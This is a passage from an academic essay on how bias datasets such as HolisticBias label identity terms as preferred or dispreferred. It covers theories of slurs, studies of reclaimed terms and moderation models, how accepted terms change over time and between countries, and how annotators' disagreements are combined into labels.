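Words that merely sound like slurs can also cause offence, although they have no derogatory meaning and nobody has prohibited them. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, reports that Stojnić and Lepore now argue that no existing theory accounts for such cases.

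Under the prohibition theory, someone who labels a term is reporting a rule about its use. The label could be authoritative if the group had made the rule and the labeller reported it correctly, including exemptions such as permission for insiders to use the word among themselves. The HolisticBias reviewers could report such a rule, but they had no power to make one for everybody else.

Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, and Bolinger both attribute a slur's offence to the speaker's choice of that word over another. For Nunberg, a slur has the same meaning as its neutral counterpart but belongs to the vocabulary of people hostile to the group, and a speaker who uses it sides with them. Bolinger assumes that competent speakers know a slur to be "the dispreferred option" for referring to the group ("dispreferred" is also the term HolisticBias uses), and argues that choosing it anyway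 signals that the speaker endorses what people associate with it.

This explains why quotation usually reduces the offence, since the person quoted chose the word. It also explains why someone who quotes a notorious racial slur in full may still attract criticism, because they could have said "the N-word" instead. Beaver and Stanley add that even a quoted slur can harm a listener.

Some speakers deny that they are sending any signal. *Contested Slurs* describes a woman who praises "Orientals" for their work ethic. When asked to stop using the word, she replies that it is just what they are called and she means nothing rude, though she knows people find it offensive. By Bolinger's reasoning, her good intentions don't excuse her, because she knows about the alternative and rejects it. The theory works less well for people who grew up using an old term and never learned another, since they are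 not choosing between two options.

Bolinger's theory is the most useful of these for a list like HolisticBias, because it also covers rudeness. Addressing a lover by a formal title is insulting, even though the title is polite, because the speaker has passed over a warmer form of address. The same reasoning can apply to terms milder than slurs, such as "hearing-impaired". It gives a further reason for labels to name the preferred alternative, because a choice of word sends a signal only in comparison with what the speaker could have said. It also implies that labelling a word dispreferred can help to make it so, because once most speakers know that the word is dispreferred, using it sends a message that it didn't send before.

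Nunberg's essay also gives reason for caution about judging words in isolation. He argues that people who judge slurs in invented sentences are guessing how others talk, often from second-hand accounts. Reviewers from the group a slur targets are better placed than most academics, since they may have heard the word used against them, but they too are guessing about speakers they have never met.

Even the wording of a label can cause offence. In 1998, Merriam-Webster's dictionary defined the N-word as "a black person" and then noted that people usually take it to be offensive. Critics, including the civil rights organisation NAACP, read this as endorsing the word. Bolinger recounts that one critic, Delphine Abraham, wanted the definition to begin by describing the word as derogatory, but did not ask the publisher to remove the entry.

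### Experiments on reclaimed terms

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether a post is judged harmful. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and filled the gaps with eight slurs or former slurs, including "queer" and "dyke". Each post was judged by two of six transgender or non-binary annotators, who assumed first that the author belonged to the group named and then that the author did not. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by a member of the group and 82.4% if written by an outsider.

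Part of this gap follows from the instructions, which made annotators more lenient towards insiders because nine of the eleven conditions that could make a post harmful applied only to outsiders. Annotators were more likely to judge an insider's post harmful when it applied the slur to other people, and less likely to judge an outsider's post harmful when it quoted a slur or objected to someone else's abuse.

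The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings, so a label on each of these eight words would have predicted very little about which posts the annotators found harmful. The experiment included no neutral terms for comparison, so this result doesn't show that wording is unimportant.

A single harm rating for the whole set would depend on who was speaking. If q is the share of posts written by insiders, the proportion judged harmful is

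0.155q + 0.824(1 - q)

This gives 22% with 90% insiders and 76% with 10% insiders. The same words in the same sentences would look mostly harmless on a forum for transgender people and mostly harmful on a forum with few transgender members.

The models that Dorn and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did badly on posts that were clearly by insiders. At least 81% of the posts each model flagged as harmful were ones the annotators had considered harmless. Telling the models who had written a post helped little, though adding worked examples improved two of the three chatbots. These systems are now several generations old.

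A larger test followed in 2026, when 19 teams entered a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues organised the competition and described it in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026). They collected 4,983 social media posts in three languages and recruited 165 native speakers. Five of these speakers per post judged whether it used a term in a reclaimed way. The systems were scored by macro F1. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts. A perfect system scores 1.

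| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share judged reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Always answering "not reclaimed" (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Best system, post only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best system, post and author's profile | 0.90 | 0.74 | not tested |

The Italian result was strong, but spelling made the task easier. In the test posts, the slur "frocio" and its plural had 43 reclaimed uses and 105 others, while all 61 uses of versions with two letters swapped, such as "forcio", were reclaimed. A system could therefore score well by recognising a spelling that insiders favour, without understanding the post. English was much harder, and annotators agreed least about the English posts.

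A use labelled "not reclaimed" also isn't necessarily an insult. The annotators judged only 17 of 121 English uses of "queer" and 5 of 456 Italian uses of "trans" to be reclaimed. Many of the others were probably neutral descriptions, since "trans" is the ordinary word. The competition therefore tested whether systems could identify reclaimed uses, which is easier than separating self-description, neutral description, insult and quotation.

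Adding the author's profile lowered a system's score in 15 of the 24 cases where Ferrando and colleagues could compare versions with and without it, although this information should help if a term's standing depends on the speaker. Some teams blamed profiles made up of phrases like "Music lover", which reveal nothing relevant.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to estimate from each user's posts and profile whether the user was LGBTQ+. Their systems did not beat the organisers' simple baseline in either language. The method would be dangerous outside research because it could expose people who have not come out, and the team explicitly does not endorse using it to infer anyone's identity. Moderators who want to treat insiders differently therefore face a conflict between fairness and privacy.

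Chance and colleagues asked 21 annotators to imagine who had written each post, which avoided having to identify the real authors. The annotators were Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and they judged 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs associated with these groups. They decided whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the group associated with the slur (an insider), and again if the author did not (an outsider). On average, the gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.30 for imagined insiders and 0.22 for outsiders. For the N-word, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.14, so Perspective's scores were much closer to the judgements about outsiders. For "bitch", which people of all genders now use casually, the scores were slightly closer to the judgements about insiders.

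Platforms are replacing Perspective with language models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority view, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, which is low at best and sometimes worse than chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions improved the results of four systems and worsened those of two. ShieldGemma, one of the four, improved mostly by becoming more lenient towards all posts, including derogatory ones.

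The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators were told to assume the author was an insider when deciding whether a use was reclaimed, while the models' basic instructions only defined the task. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, which makes their majority view an unreliable standard.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Chance and Chang tested systems such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the winning English entry in the competition used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. Current models may well be better at detecting clues such as "some of us". But if a post contains no clue to its author, a stronger model has no more information about the speaker than a weaker one.

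### Terms that people dislike whoever says them

A defender of word-level labels could reply that most terms on a list are nothing like "crip". For example, HolisticBias and the list by Hutchinson and colleagues both mark "wheelchair-bound" as a problem, and no well-known movement seeks to reclaim it. The lists reflect the views of reviewers and people who write guides, not a survey of wheelchair users, but most wheelchair users plausibly dislike the term.

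The case for labelling a term regardless of who uses it is strongest when people object to what the term implies. "Wheelchair-bound" and "confined to a wheelchair" both suggest that the chair restricts its user, when it lets the person move around. That is misleading whether a doctor, a friend or another wheelchair user says it, so the objection doesn't depend on the speaker. It could be reasonable to label both phrases as ones to avoid when describing other people.

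A label of "dispreferred" would not cover every use of "wheelchair-bound". A man who uses the word for himself may find that it fits his experience, and a patient who quotes it from a medical report is repeating someone else's wording.

The reply also doesn't cover every term on the list. People who prefer "with dyslexia" to "dyslexic" are not usually objecting to a false statement, and the British dyslexic people whom Pearson and colleagues surveyed liked "dyslexic" best. For terms like these, the label depends on whom the researchers ask, and the speaker may matter too. Reviewers could separate the two kinds of term by recording why they object. An objection to what a word implies is likely to hold for most speakers, but if reviewers object to outsiders using the word, the label needs to mention the speaker.

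## How accepted terms change over time and differ between countries

Even a label that specified the speaker as well as the word would apply only to one place at one time. In 1950, American parents founded an organisation for their sons and daughters with "Mentally Retarded Children" in its name. The organisation, now called The Arc, dropped the phrase long ago. Researchers who label identity terms therefore need to know why such changes happen and whether they can keep a list up to date.

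### Why terms change

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known explanation, which he called the "euphemism treadmill", in a newspaper article, *The Game of the Name* (1994). He argued that people's attitudes attach to the concept, not the word. If they look down on a group, a new name for it will pick up the same contempt, and polite speakers will soon need another.

"Special needs" began as a kinder way to refer to disability, but "special" then became a playground taunt. In *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism*, Gernsbacher and colleagues (2016) found that people judged someone described as having "special needs" more negatively than someone described as having a disability.

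Terms also change for other reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

| Cause of change | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Euphemism treadmill | People start to use the replacement as an insult, or it makes them judge the group more harshly |
| Campaign by the people named | Members of the group demand a new term before the press and most other members adopt it |
| Reclamation | Members use a former insult for themselves with pride |
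| Official renaming | Laws and forms change on a known date, whatever happens in everyday speech |
| Backlash | A discouraged word becomes more common again, and its users present this as defiance |

Accepted terms can change for several reasons at once. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart just by counting how often a word appears in print, because "Negro" would become rarer whether it had turned into an insult or activists had persuaded people to prefer "Black". Researchers also need to know who wanted the change and what reasons they gave.

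### From "mental retardation" to "intellectual disability"

In the early twentieth century, American specialists classified people with intellectual disabilities by severity as "idiots", "imbeciles" and "morons". The psychologist Henry Goddard introduced "moron" as a technical term in 1910. All three words became everyday insults, and professionals replaced them. The main American professional association in the field had "Idiotic and Feeble-Minded Persons" in its name when it began in 1876. It changed this to "the Feeble-Minded" in 1906, "Mental Deficiency" in 1933, "Mental Retardation" in 1987 and "Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities" in 2007.

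This sequence is strong evidence for the treadmill, but the treadmill doesn't explain how "mental retardation" lost its official status. People with intellectual disabilities and their families campaigned against the term. In October 2010, President Obama signed Rosa's Law, which replaced it with "intellectual disability" in federal health, education and labour laws. The law was named after Rosa Marcellino, a nine-year-old girl with Down syndrome whose family had pressed for a similar law in Maryland.

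The diagnostic manuals changed their terms later, and they still differ. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association adopted "intellectual disability (intellectual developmental disorder)" in its manual, DSM-5, and in 2022 it reversed the order of the two names. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, in effect since 2022, uses "disorders of intellectual development". A researcher who wanted to defer to official usage would have to choose among the terms used in the law and the two manuals.

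The older word returned to public use as an insult in 2025. Researchers at Montclair State University reported that posts containing it on the social network X roughly tripled after Elon Musk, the network's owner, used it in January. In April the podcaster Joe Rogan celebrated its return as a cultural victory, and in November President Trump applied it to Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota. The count of posts may exaggerate the revival, since it would include posts that quoted the word to object to it. Rogan's remark is better evidence of backlash, because he was welcoming the end of a taboo.

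"Intellectual disability" has so far not become an insult to a comparable extent, perhaps because it is too long to shout easily, although the euphemism treadmill implies that it would. The revival of the older word also doesn't suggest that people with intellectual disabilities have changed their minds about it. In 2025 people were mostly using the word to insult each other, so a researcher who judged acceptability by frequency would have wrongly concluded that it was becoming more acceptable.

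### The rise of person-first language and the turn against it

Person-first language also began with people who disliked the word "retarded". In 1974, people with intellectual disabilities in Oregon were planning a conference when, according to the movement's own history, one of them complained about the word and wanted to be known as a person first. The group called itself People First, and others elsewhere took up the name. In 1983, activists with AIDS made a similar demand in the Denver Principles, a statement that rejected "victims" in favour of "people with AIDS".

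Congress adopted person-first language in 1990, when it passed the Americans with Disabilities Act and renamed the Education of the Handicapped Act the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act. The National Federation of the Blind passed a resolution against person-first language in 1993, and in 1999 Jim Sinclair set out an autistic person's objections in *Why I Dislike "Person First" Language*. American style authorities took much longer to respond, and the National Center on Disability and Journalism kept its person-first default until 2021.

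This change happened largely because different people were being heard. The treadmill does not explain it, since "person with autism" never became an insult. People with intellectual disabilities started the campaign for person-first language, while blind, Deaf and autistic people led the opposition. Two lists compiled thirty years apart could therefore give "with autism" opposite labels even if no individual had changed their mind. Dating the labels would not show why they differed unless each label also identified the people consulted.

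### "Negro", "Black" and "African American"

The sociologist Tom W. Smith used polls to trace changes in the accepted term for Black Americans in *Changing Racial Labels* (1992). For much of the twentieth century "Negro" was the respectful term, and the *New York Times* began to capitalise it in 1930 as a mark of respect. Many Black Americans then considered "black" insulting.

Stokely Carmichael, who popularised the slogan "Black Power" in 1966, argued that "Negro" implied inferiority. In a 1968 *Newsweek* poll, more than two-thirds of Black Americans still preferred "Negro", but by 1974 a majority preferred "Black". Activists had campaigned for the change by reclaiming "Black", a word that many people disliked. An accurate label for "Negro" would have gone from preferred to dispreferred in about six years.

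In 1988 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called for the use of "African American", which refers to ancestry in the same way as "Italian American". The term spread widely but did not displace "Black". When Gallup asked Black adults in 2021 which they preferred, about six in ten said it didn't matter, and the rest were split roughly evenly. The *Newsweek* and Gallup figures are not directly comparable, because fewer people state a firm preference when a poll offers "doesn't matter" as an answer.

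The government was slow to follow. The 2010 census form still included "Negro" beside "Black" and "African Am.", and Congress did not remove "Negro" and "Oriental" from federal law until 2016. Rosa's Law, by contrast, replaced "mental retardation" in some federal laws while the term was still a clinical diagnosis. Official terms can therefore change decades after ordinary usage or before professional usage, so the date of an official change is a poor guide to when a group's preference shifted.

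These cases also make it harder to decide whom to consult. In 1968, activists already preferred the term that most Black Americans would soon adopt, while a poll would still have recorded the fading preference for the older one. But activists' preferences do not reliably predict what most people will come to prefer. "Latinx" had similar backing from activists, and as it became better known, opposition to it grew faster than support.

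### The same words in different countries

"Disabled people" and "people with disabilities" are understood differently in Britain and the United States. The British preference for "disabled people" draws on the social model of disability, which distinguishes impairment from disability. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British campaign group, published that distinction in 1976. On that model, "people with disabilities" wrongly locates the problem in the person. American supporters of person-first language object to "disabled people" because it puts the condition first. Writers in the two countries can therefore reject each other's preferred phrase out of the same concern for respect.

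In 2005 Javier Romañach and Manuel Lobato, two members of an independent living forum in Spain, proposed the term "diversidad funcional" (functional diversity) because it doesn't suggest that something is missing. CERMI, the main alliance of Spanish disability organisations, prefers "personas con discapacidad" (people with disabilities). Parliament chose CERMI's preferred term in 2024, when it removed "disminuidos" (roughly "diminished people") from the constitution. "Diversidad funcional" could reasonably be labelled "polarizing", but someone translating an American word list would have no reason to include it, because it has no established English equivalent.

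Researchers in different countries also differ over which groups a test should cover. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias tests in many languages, found 24 social dimensions in use. Some researchers outside the United States saw racism as mainly a problem in English-speaking countries, and studies in Sweden and South Korea merged racism with bias about ethnicity and nationality. Other teams added dimensions that American tests lack, such as caste and family structure.

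### What happened to the labels in translation

The multilingual versions of HolisticBias had to handle these differences. For *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, the Meta team selected 118 descriptors: 44 that a translation system had most often turned into something offensive, 45 that it had translated inconsistently, and 29 chosen at random. They left out terms specific to the United States, such as "Cuban-American", and terms that are nearly always pejorative, such as "trailer trash".

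The published list of 118 terms has no acceptability labels. This is a substantial omission because the 2022 reviewers had marked at least 12 of its 22 ability terms as dispreferred, including "dyslexic", "mute" and "who is deaf". The team did change some wording, such as replacing "neurodiverse" with "neurodivergent", although the HolisticBias reviewers had rejected both words.

The team told translators to look terms up in dictionaries and encyclopedias rather than rely on personal experience, which it regarded as a source of bias. HolisticBias had instead obtained its labels by asking people with experience of the terms. A dictionary can show that a word is an insult, but it rarely shows whether Deaf people in Latvia prefer one ordinary phrase to another.

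The guidelines for *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* were better on this point, as they instructed linguists to preserve each term's connotations and to learn the community's preferred vocabulary before translating unfamiliar terms. Even so, grammar sometimes determined the wording. Spanish adjectives change with gender and number, so "deaf" needs four forms: "sordo", "sorda", "sordos" and "sordas". For "hard-of-hearing", translators could use "con sordera", which has the same form for everyone. But it literally means "with deafness", so an English adjective that the reviewers had accepted became a person-first phrase about a different degree of hearing loss.

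Many terms had no usable equivalent in at least one language. Of the team's 300,752 English sentences, only 152,720 (51%) had a match in all eight languages. The data files give each sentence an identifier for its descriptor but don't include the descriptor's label. An appendix prints labels beside the English terms, apparently those from 2022. A user could link these labels to the translations, but the linguists who checked the translations judged accuracy and grammar and did not survey the people described. The HiTZ Center records whether each Basque descriptor goes before or after the noun, but its documentation doesn't mention acceptability.

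Machine translation can change a term's standing more drastically. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a Meta system to translate the HolisticBias sentences into 164 languages, then searched the results for words on lists of offensive terms. The English sentences contained none, but 0% to 5% of the translations did, depending on the language. The 5% maximum is partly artificial because the team excluded languages with higher rates, whose word lists they distrusted. In about three-quarters of the offensive translations, the offensive word corresponded to the descriptor. For example, the Catalan translation of "Hi! I'm a gangly child" contained a word meaning "bastard".

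Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2025), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments Using Facebook's Holistic Bias Dataset*, took the terms marked dispreferred, translated them automatically into German, French and Italian, and added synonyms and grammatical variants. They then tested whether these words appeared unusually often in cases that the court had dismissed or approved.

Many of the resulting words had nothing to do with social groups. "Entitled" became "berechtigt" in German, which means "authorised", and "intitulé" in French, which usually means the title of a document. "Intitulé" appeared 709 times in the training data, 84% of them in dismissed cases compared with 76% expected, which reflects how legal documents are written rather than prejudice. The German list also included "kürzer", presumably from "shorter", which HolisticBias marks as dispreferred for people. German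 speakers use "kürzer" for things like ropes and deadlines, and would call a shorter person "kleiner".

Other labels depended on English distinctions that were lost in translation. English has both "Arab" and "Arabic", for example, but French uses "arabe" for both the people and the language. HolisticBias labels "who is hard of hearing" as dispreferred but not "hard-of-hearing". German uses "schwerhörig" for both, and the Swiss study counted it as dispreferred. The study also counted "autistisch" ("autistic") as dispreferred, although the 2022 reviewers had accepted "autistic" and rejected "with autism". The added synonyms may have reversed the label, or a later version of HolisticBias may already have done so.

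Wehnert and colleagues acknowledge that a term's English connotations may not carry over to Switzerland. They conclude that they found quirks of legal language around words like "victim" rather than social bias. This is a good reason to have reviewers in each country make new acceptability labels instead of translating existing ones.

### How much a "living" list changed

Meta had promised that HolisticBias would change over time, and it did produce a new version. Wehnert and colleagues give the following counts.

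| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique descriptors | 620 | 769 |
| Marked dispreferred | 48 | 70 |
| Axes with a dispreferred term | 3 | 8 |
| Share marked dispreferred (calculated) | 7.7% | 9.1% |

At least five axes that had no dispreferred terms in 2022 therefore gained some, which partly fills the original gap in reviewing. The vocabulary also improved, as Esiobu and colleagues report results for "Arab", which the 2022 list lacked. They also report results for "Oriental", and warn that some terms in their table are not the ones group members prefer.

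These totals don't show whether anyone reconsidered an existing label. The 22 extra dispreferred labels could all be on new words, or some old words could have gained the label while others lost it. The revisions also seem to have been infrequent. Version 1.1 was in use by 2023, and the Swiss study and *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, both published in 2025, still relied on it. If "neurodivergent" has become more acceptable since 2022, the list might not reflect that.

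Esiobu and colleagues argue that lists of groups should evolve constantly as society changes, but results from different years then stop being comparable. For example, they measure bias as the percentage of groups for which a model's rate of negative responses exceeds its rate across all prompts. New terms change both the number of groups and the overall rate.

Suppose that a list has four terms with equal numbers of prompts, and a model responds negatively to them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The background rate is 25%. Two of the four terms exceed it, so the bias score is 50%. The list's makers then add two outdated terms, to which the same model responds negatively 60% and 80% of the time. The background rises to

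(10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 60 + 80) / 6 = 40%

Only the two new terms now exceed it, so the score falls to 2/6, or 33%. The model appears less biased, even though it has not changed and the longer list has exposed its worst responses.

Version numbers prevent this confusion only if researchers report them. In 2022 Costa-jussà and colleagues used a dataset with the same name as Smith and colleagues' but about 13,000 more sentences. The descriptor counts also differ. The table published in 2022 has 594 entries, 44 of them dispreferred, while Wehnert and colleagues count 620 descriptors in version 1.0, 48 of them dispreferred. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* reports using every descriptor in version 1.1 except those already in the earlier multilingual set. Version 1.1 has 769 descriptors and the earlier set has 118, which should leave 651, but the paper has 514. The teams may have counted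 spelling variants differently or worked from different files.

A researcher who wants to compare a new model with an old result can run the new model on the old version of the list, to keep the comparison fair, and also on the current version, to cover today's vocabulary. Running the old model on the current version would also work, but companies often withdraw old models.

Changes to the labels need the same care as changes to the words. If a study reports an average for all dispreferred terms, relabelling "neurodivergent" would alter that average even if the test sentences and the model's responses stayed the same. A later researcher could reconstruct the original group of terms only if the dataset's makers had kept the old label, with its date and country, alongside the new one.

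## What annotation can and cannot establish

Anyone who wants current labels for a word list has to collect new judgements, which AI researchers usually do by annotation. People, or sometimes models, label words or sentences, and the researchers combine these labels into one per item. They often report how well the annotators agreed as a sign of quality. Annotation can show what particular people think of a word. Whether it can also show that the word is acceptable depends partly on the annotators' instructions.

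### Recording opinions and applying rules

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for annotators' own opinions, for example by asking autistic people whether they like "with autism", and treat disagreement as information. In prescriptive annotation, researchers set a rule and annotators apply it regardless of their own views, for example by marking every breach of a newspaper's style guide. Disagreement then means that someone made a mistake or that the rule is unclear.

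To test the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone judged the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
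|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but works for more than two annotators. The detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement, but the short definition did not. People who received only the definition apparently relied on their own opinions.

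A kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators understood and followed the guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines were right. Annotators told to mark every hyphenated identity term as dispreferred would agree almost perfectly, and they would reject "hard-of-hearing" for no good reason. Low agreement is also hard to interpret when researchers ask for opinions, because it can mean that annotators hold different views or that some of them were careless.

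The HolisticBias labels mix the two approaches. The reviewers gave their own views, but the researchers published at most one label per term, as if everyone had applied the same rule. There is no written rule for outsiders to check. Röttger and colleagues call data "an undesirable middle ground" when it neither records a range of opinions nor applies one consistently. Written guidelines at least let people see which opinion the labels express and object to it.

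### Whose judgements the labels report

Annotation arguably cannot settle whether a term is acceptable. Labels record the judgements of the people asked, which depend on who those people are. Combining these judgements into one label requires deciding whose judgement counts. Even a complete record of what people accept would not, by itself, settle what anyone should say.

A label records someone's judgement, even if only that of whoever wrote the guidelines. A defender of annotation can argue that judgements are often good evidence. Doctors rely on a radiologist's judgement of a scan because later tests usually confirm it. No later test can confirm that a word is acceptable, but annotation may not need one, because a word's standing within a group consists largely of what the group's members think of it. Researchers who ask enough members are therefore observing that standing directly.

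This reply defends large surveys well, but most annotation projects are much smaller. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, all from the population of interest. They cite a study that reached 641 people but covered only 15 posts. Collecting a hundred judgements on each of the 594 entries in HolisticBias would require 59,400 judgements from members of many different groups. Individual judgements can also be unstable. A preliminary study in Rizvi's *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) checked whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels, and Rizvi took the results as a sign of the task's difficulty.

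Labels also depend on who the annotators are. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 social media comments that they considered ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, and 25 that they did not. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States to rate up to ten comments each for ableism on a ten-point scale. The ableist comments averaged 7.15 among disabled participants and 6.19 among non-disabled participants. If a score of 7 or more counted as ableist, the average comment in this set would be labelled ableist using disabled participants' ratings but not using those of non-disabled participants.

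Recruiting only members of the relevant group reduces this problem, but the members still disagree. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) recruited 110 disabled people, all with a degree and some training in diversity or disability issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote seven short stories about characters with different disabilities, and 15 to 18 people with the relevant disability annotated each one. The researchers had already tested the stories on three people from each group and kept only those that at least two found ableist.

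The participants first read a definition of ableism, and all at least somewhat agreed with it. They then wrote 276 annotations, 210 on single sentences and 66 on whole stories, in which they identified a problem, explained it and suggested a correction. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disability. In two of the seven groups, at most half the participants found the story as a whole ableist, although the researchers had selected it for its ableism. As in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people who shared a definition still reached different verdicts.

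These figures may exaggerate how much people would disagree about single words, because many of the objections were to what a story implied rather than to the identity terms in it. In a follow-up study, for example, a third of participants objected to a line in which a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as she makes coffee.

Annotators' own disabilities also affect what they notice. Each of the four people who judged the prompts for DisaBench gave their highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. Kim and colleagues found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31 when pairs of these annotators judged whether a model's answer was harmful. For answers that might express pity or glorify disabled people, kappa was 0.09, which is barely better than chance.

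### Terms on which nearly everyone agrees

Some judgements, however, hardly vary, which is the best evidence against the claim that everything depends on whom researchers ask. In Phutane and colleagues' study, disabled and non-disabled participants gave the 25 harmless comments almost the same average score (2.23 and 2.25). The DisaBench annotators agreed most about stereotyping and dangerous physical advice, such as telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan. They also ranked the categories of prompts in nearly the same order, even though some of them gave higher ratings throughout. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries where people differed widely over sexually explicit language, but people in every country regarded support for mass murder as very harmful.

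Annotation can identify words that almost everyone in a group rejects, provided that enough people take part, because it then makes little difference which members the researchers ask. If 30 randomly chosen members all reject a word, researchers can be 95% confident that less than about 10% of the group would accept it. If they ask only three and all three reject it, that share could be as high as 63%.

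A label backed by 30 or more consistent judgements would be good evidence of the group's opinion. "Wheelchair-bound" might well get such a label. But the words most likely to be rejected almost unanimously are slurs, which the HolisticBias researchers left out, and people are more likely to disagree about the milder terms that remain. Kim and colleagues similarly propose separating outputs that no model should ever produce from those whose acceptability depends on a community's preferences. Most choices between "autistic" and "with autism", or "disabled people" and "people with disabilities", would belong in the second category.

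### Combining disagreement into one label

When people disagree, a single label requires a rule for combining their answers. Even a simple majority depends on how many people of each kind took part. Suppose that 80% of autistic adults and 30% of parents of autistic children prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism". These figures are invented, although real surveys have also found gaps between the two groups. If *a* is the proportion of autistic adults in a sample that otherwise consists of parents, the overall share who prefer "autistic person" is

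0.80*a* + 0.30(1 - *a*) = 0.30 + 0.50*a*

| Autistic adults in the sample | Parents in the sample | Prefer "autistic person" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 80% |

The majority preference changes once autistic adults exceed 40% of the sample. Among 1,000 respondents, support for "autistic person" would be 49.5% with 390 autistic adults and 50.5% with 410. The preferred term would change because 20 more autistic adults and 20 fewer parents had answered, even though opinion within each group had stayed the same. A larger sample with the same mixture of people would only estimate the result of that mixture more precisely.

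Majority votes can also hide many objections. For *AUTALIC*, a dataset of language about autism, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences from Reddit. Nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, attended an orientation session before labelling. Three of them judged each sentence as ableist, not ableist or in need of more context, and the majority label became the official one. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.25, which is low, but most of the sentences were harmless, so agreement by chance was very likely. Given how often the annotators used each label, this kappa means that any two of them agreed about 82% of the time.

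By majority vote, 242 sentences were ableist. But the three annotators had used the label "ableist" 1,023 times, and those 242 sentences could account for at most 726 of the labels. The vote must therefore have overruled a lone "ableist" label on at least 297 other sentences, more than the number it classed as ableist. Rizvi and colleagues also released the individual labels, so other researchers can recover these objections and combine the labels differently.

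The rule for counting answers that annotators disagree on can change a headline result. On DisaBench, both annotators found about 67 of the 525 model answers harmful, and they disagreed on another 143. The overall rate of harm would have been about 13% if all the disputed answers had been counted as safe, and 40% if all had been counted as harmful. A fifth person settled the disputes and found 57 of these answers harmful, so Kim and colleagues reported a rate of 23.6%.

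Smith, Chilton and Bragg used a more inclusive rule to combine annotations, keeping any phrase that at least two of their 16 participants had flagged for a similar reason. A majority vote would have discarded a phrase with only two objections. Both rules are reasonable for some purposes. A teaching tool can reasonably mention an objection that few people share, but a filter that deleted posts on the same basis would remove a lot of harmless speech.

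The best reply to this part of the argument is that researchers who have to choose whose views count more can still choose for good reasons. There is a good reason to give autistic adults more say than parents over what autistic adults are called, and researchers can state it before they collect any data. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) use a version of the AUTALIC labels that similarly gives more weight to annotators who are autistic or whose answers to psychological tests suggest accepting attitudes towards autism.

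Giving extra weight to annotators who are autistic or have accepting attitudes is more open than taking a majority vote, which also involves a choice but looks neutral. However, these are very different grounds for extra weight. Autistic annotators have a stake in the answer whatever they think. Choosing people for their attitudes partly selects for a particular answer, so the result is weaker evidence of what autistic people in general would say.

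Giving autistic people more weight does not produce a consensus either. The same researchers asked two autistic adults to label 100 randomly chosen sentences from the dataset, and they disagreed on 52, about as many as if they had chosen labels by tossing coins. The annotators then discussed the disputed sentences and agreed on joint labels. The discussion may well have improved the labels, because each could explain references the other had missed, but two other autistic people might have agreed on different ones.

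Researchers could publish each group's results separately instead of choosing a rule for combining them. That would be more informative, but it would not produce a single label. If they want a single label, they have to give reasons for their rule, and more annotations cannot provide those reasons.

### From what people accept to what others should say

Suppose researchers asked every autistic adult, and 80% preferred "autistic person". To conclude that a journalist should use that term, they would also need a further premise, for example that people should generally use the names others want for themselves.

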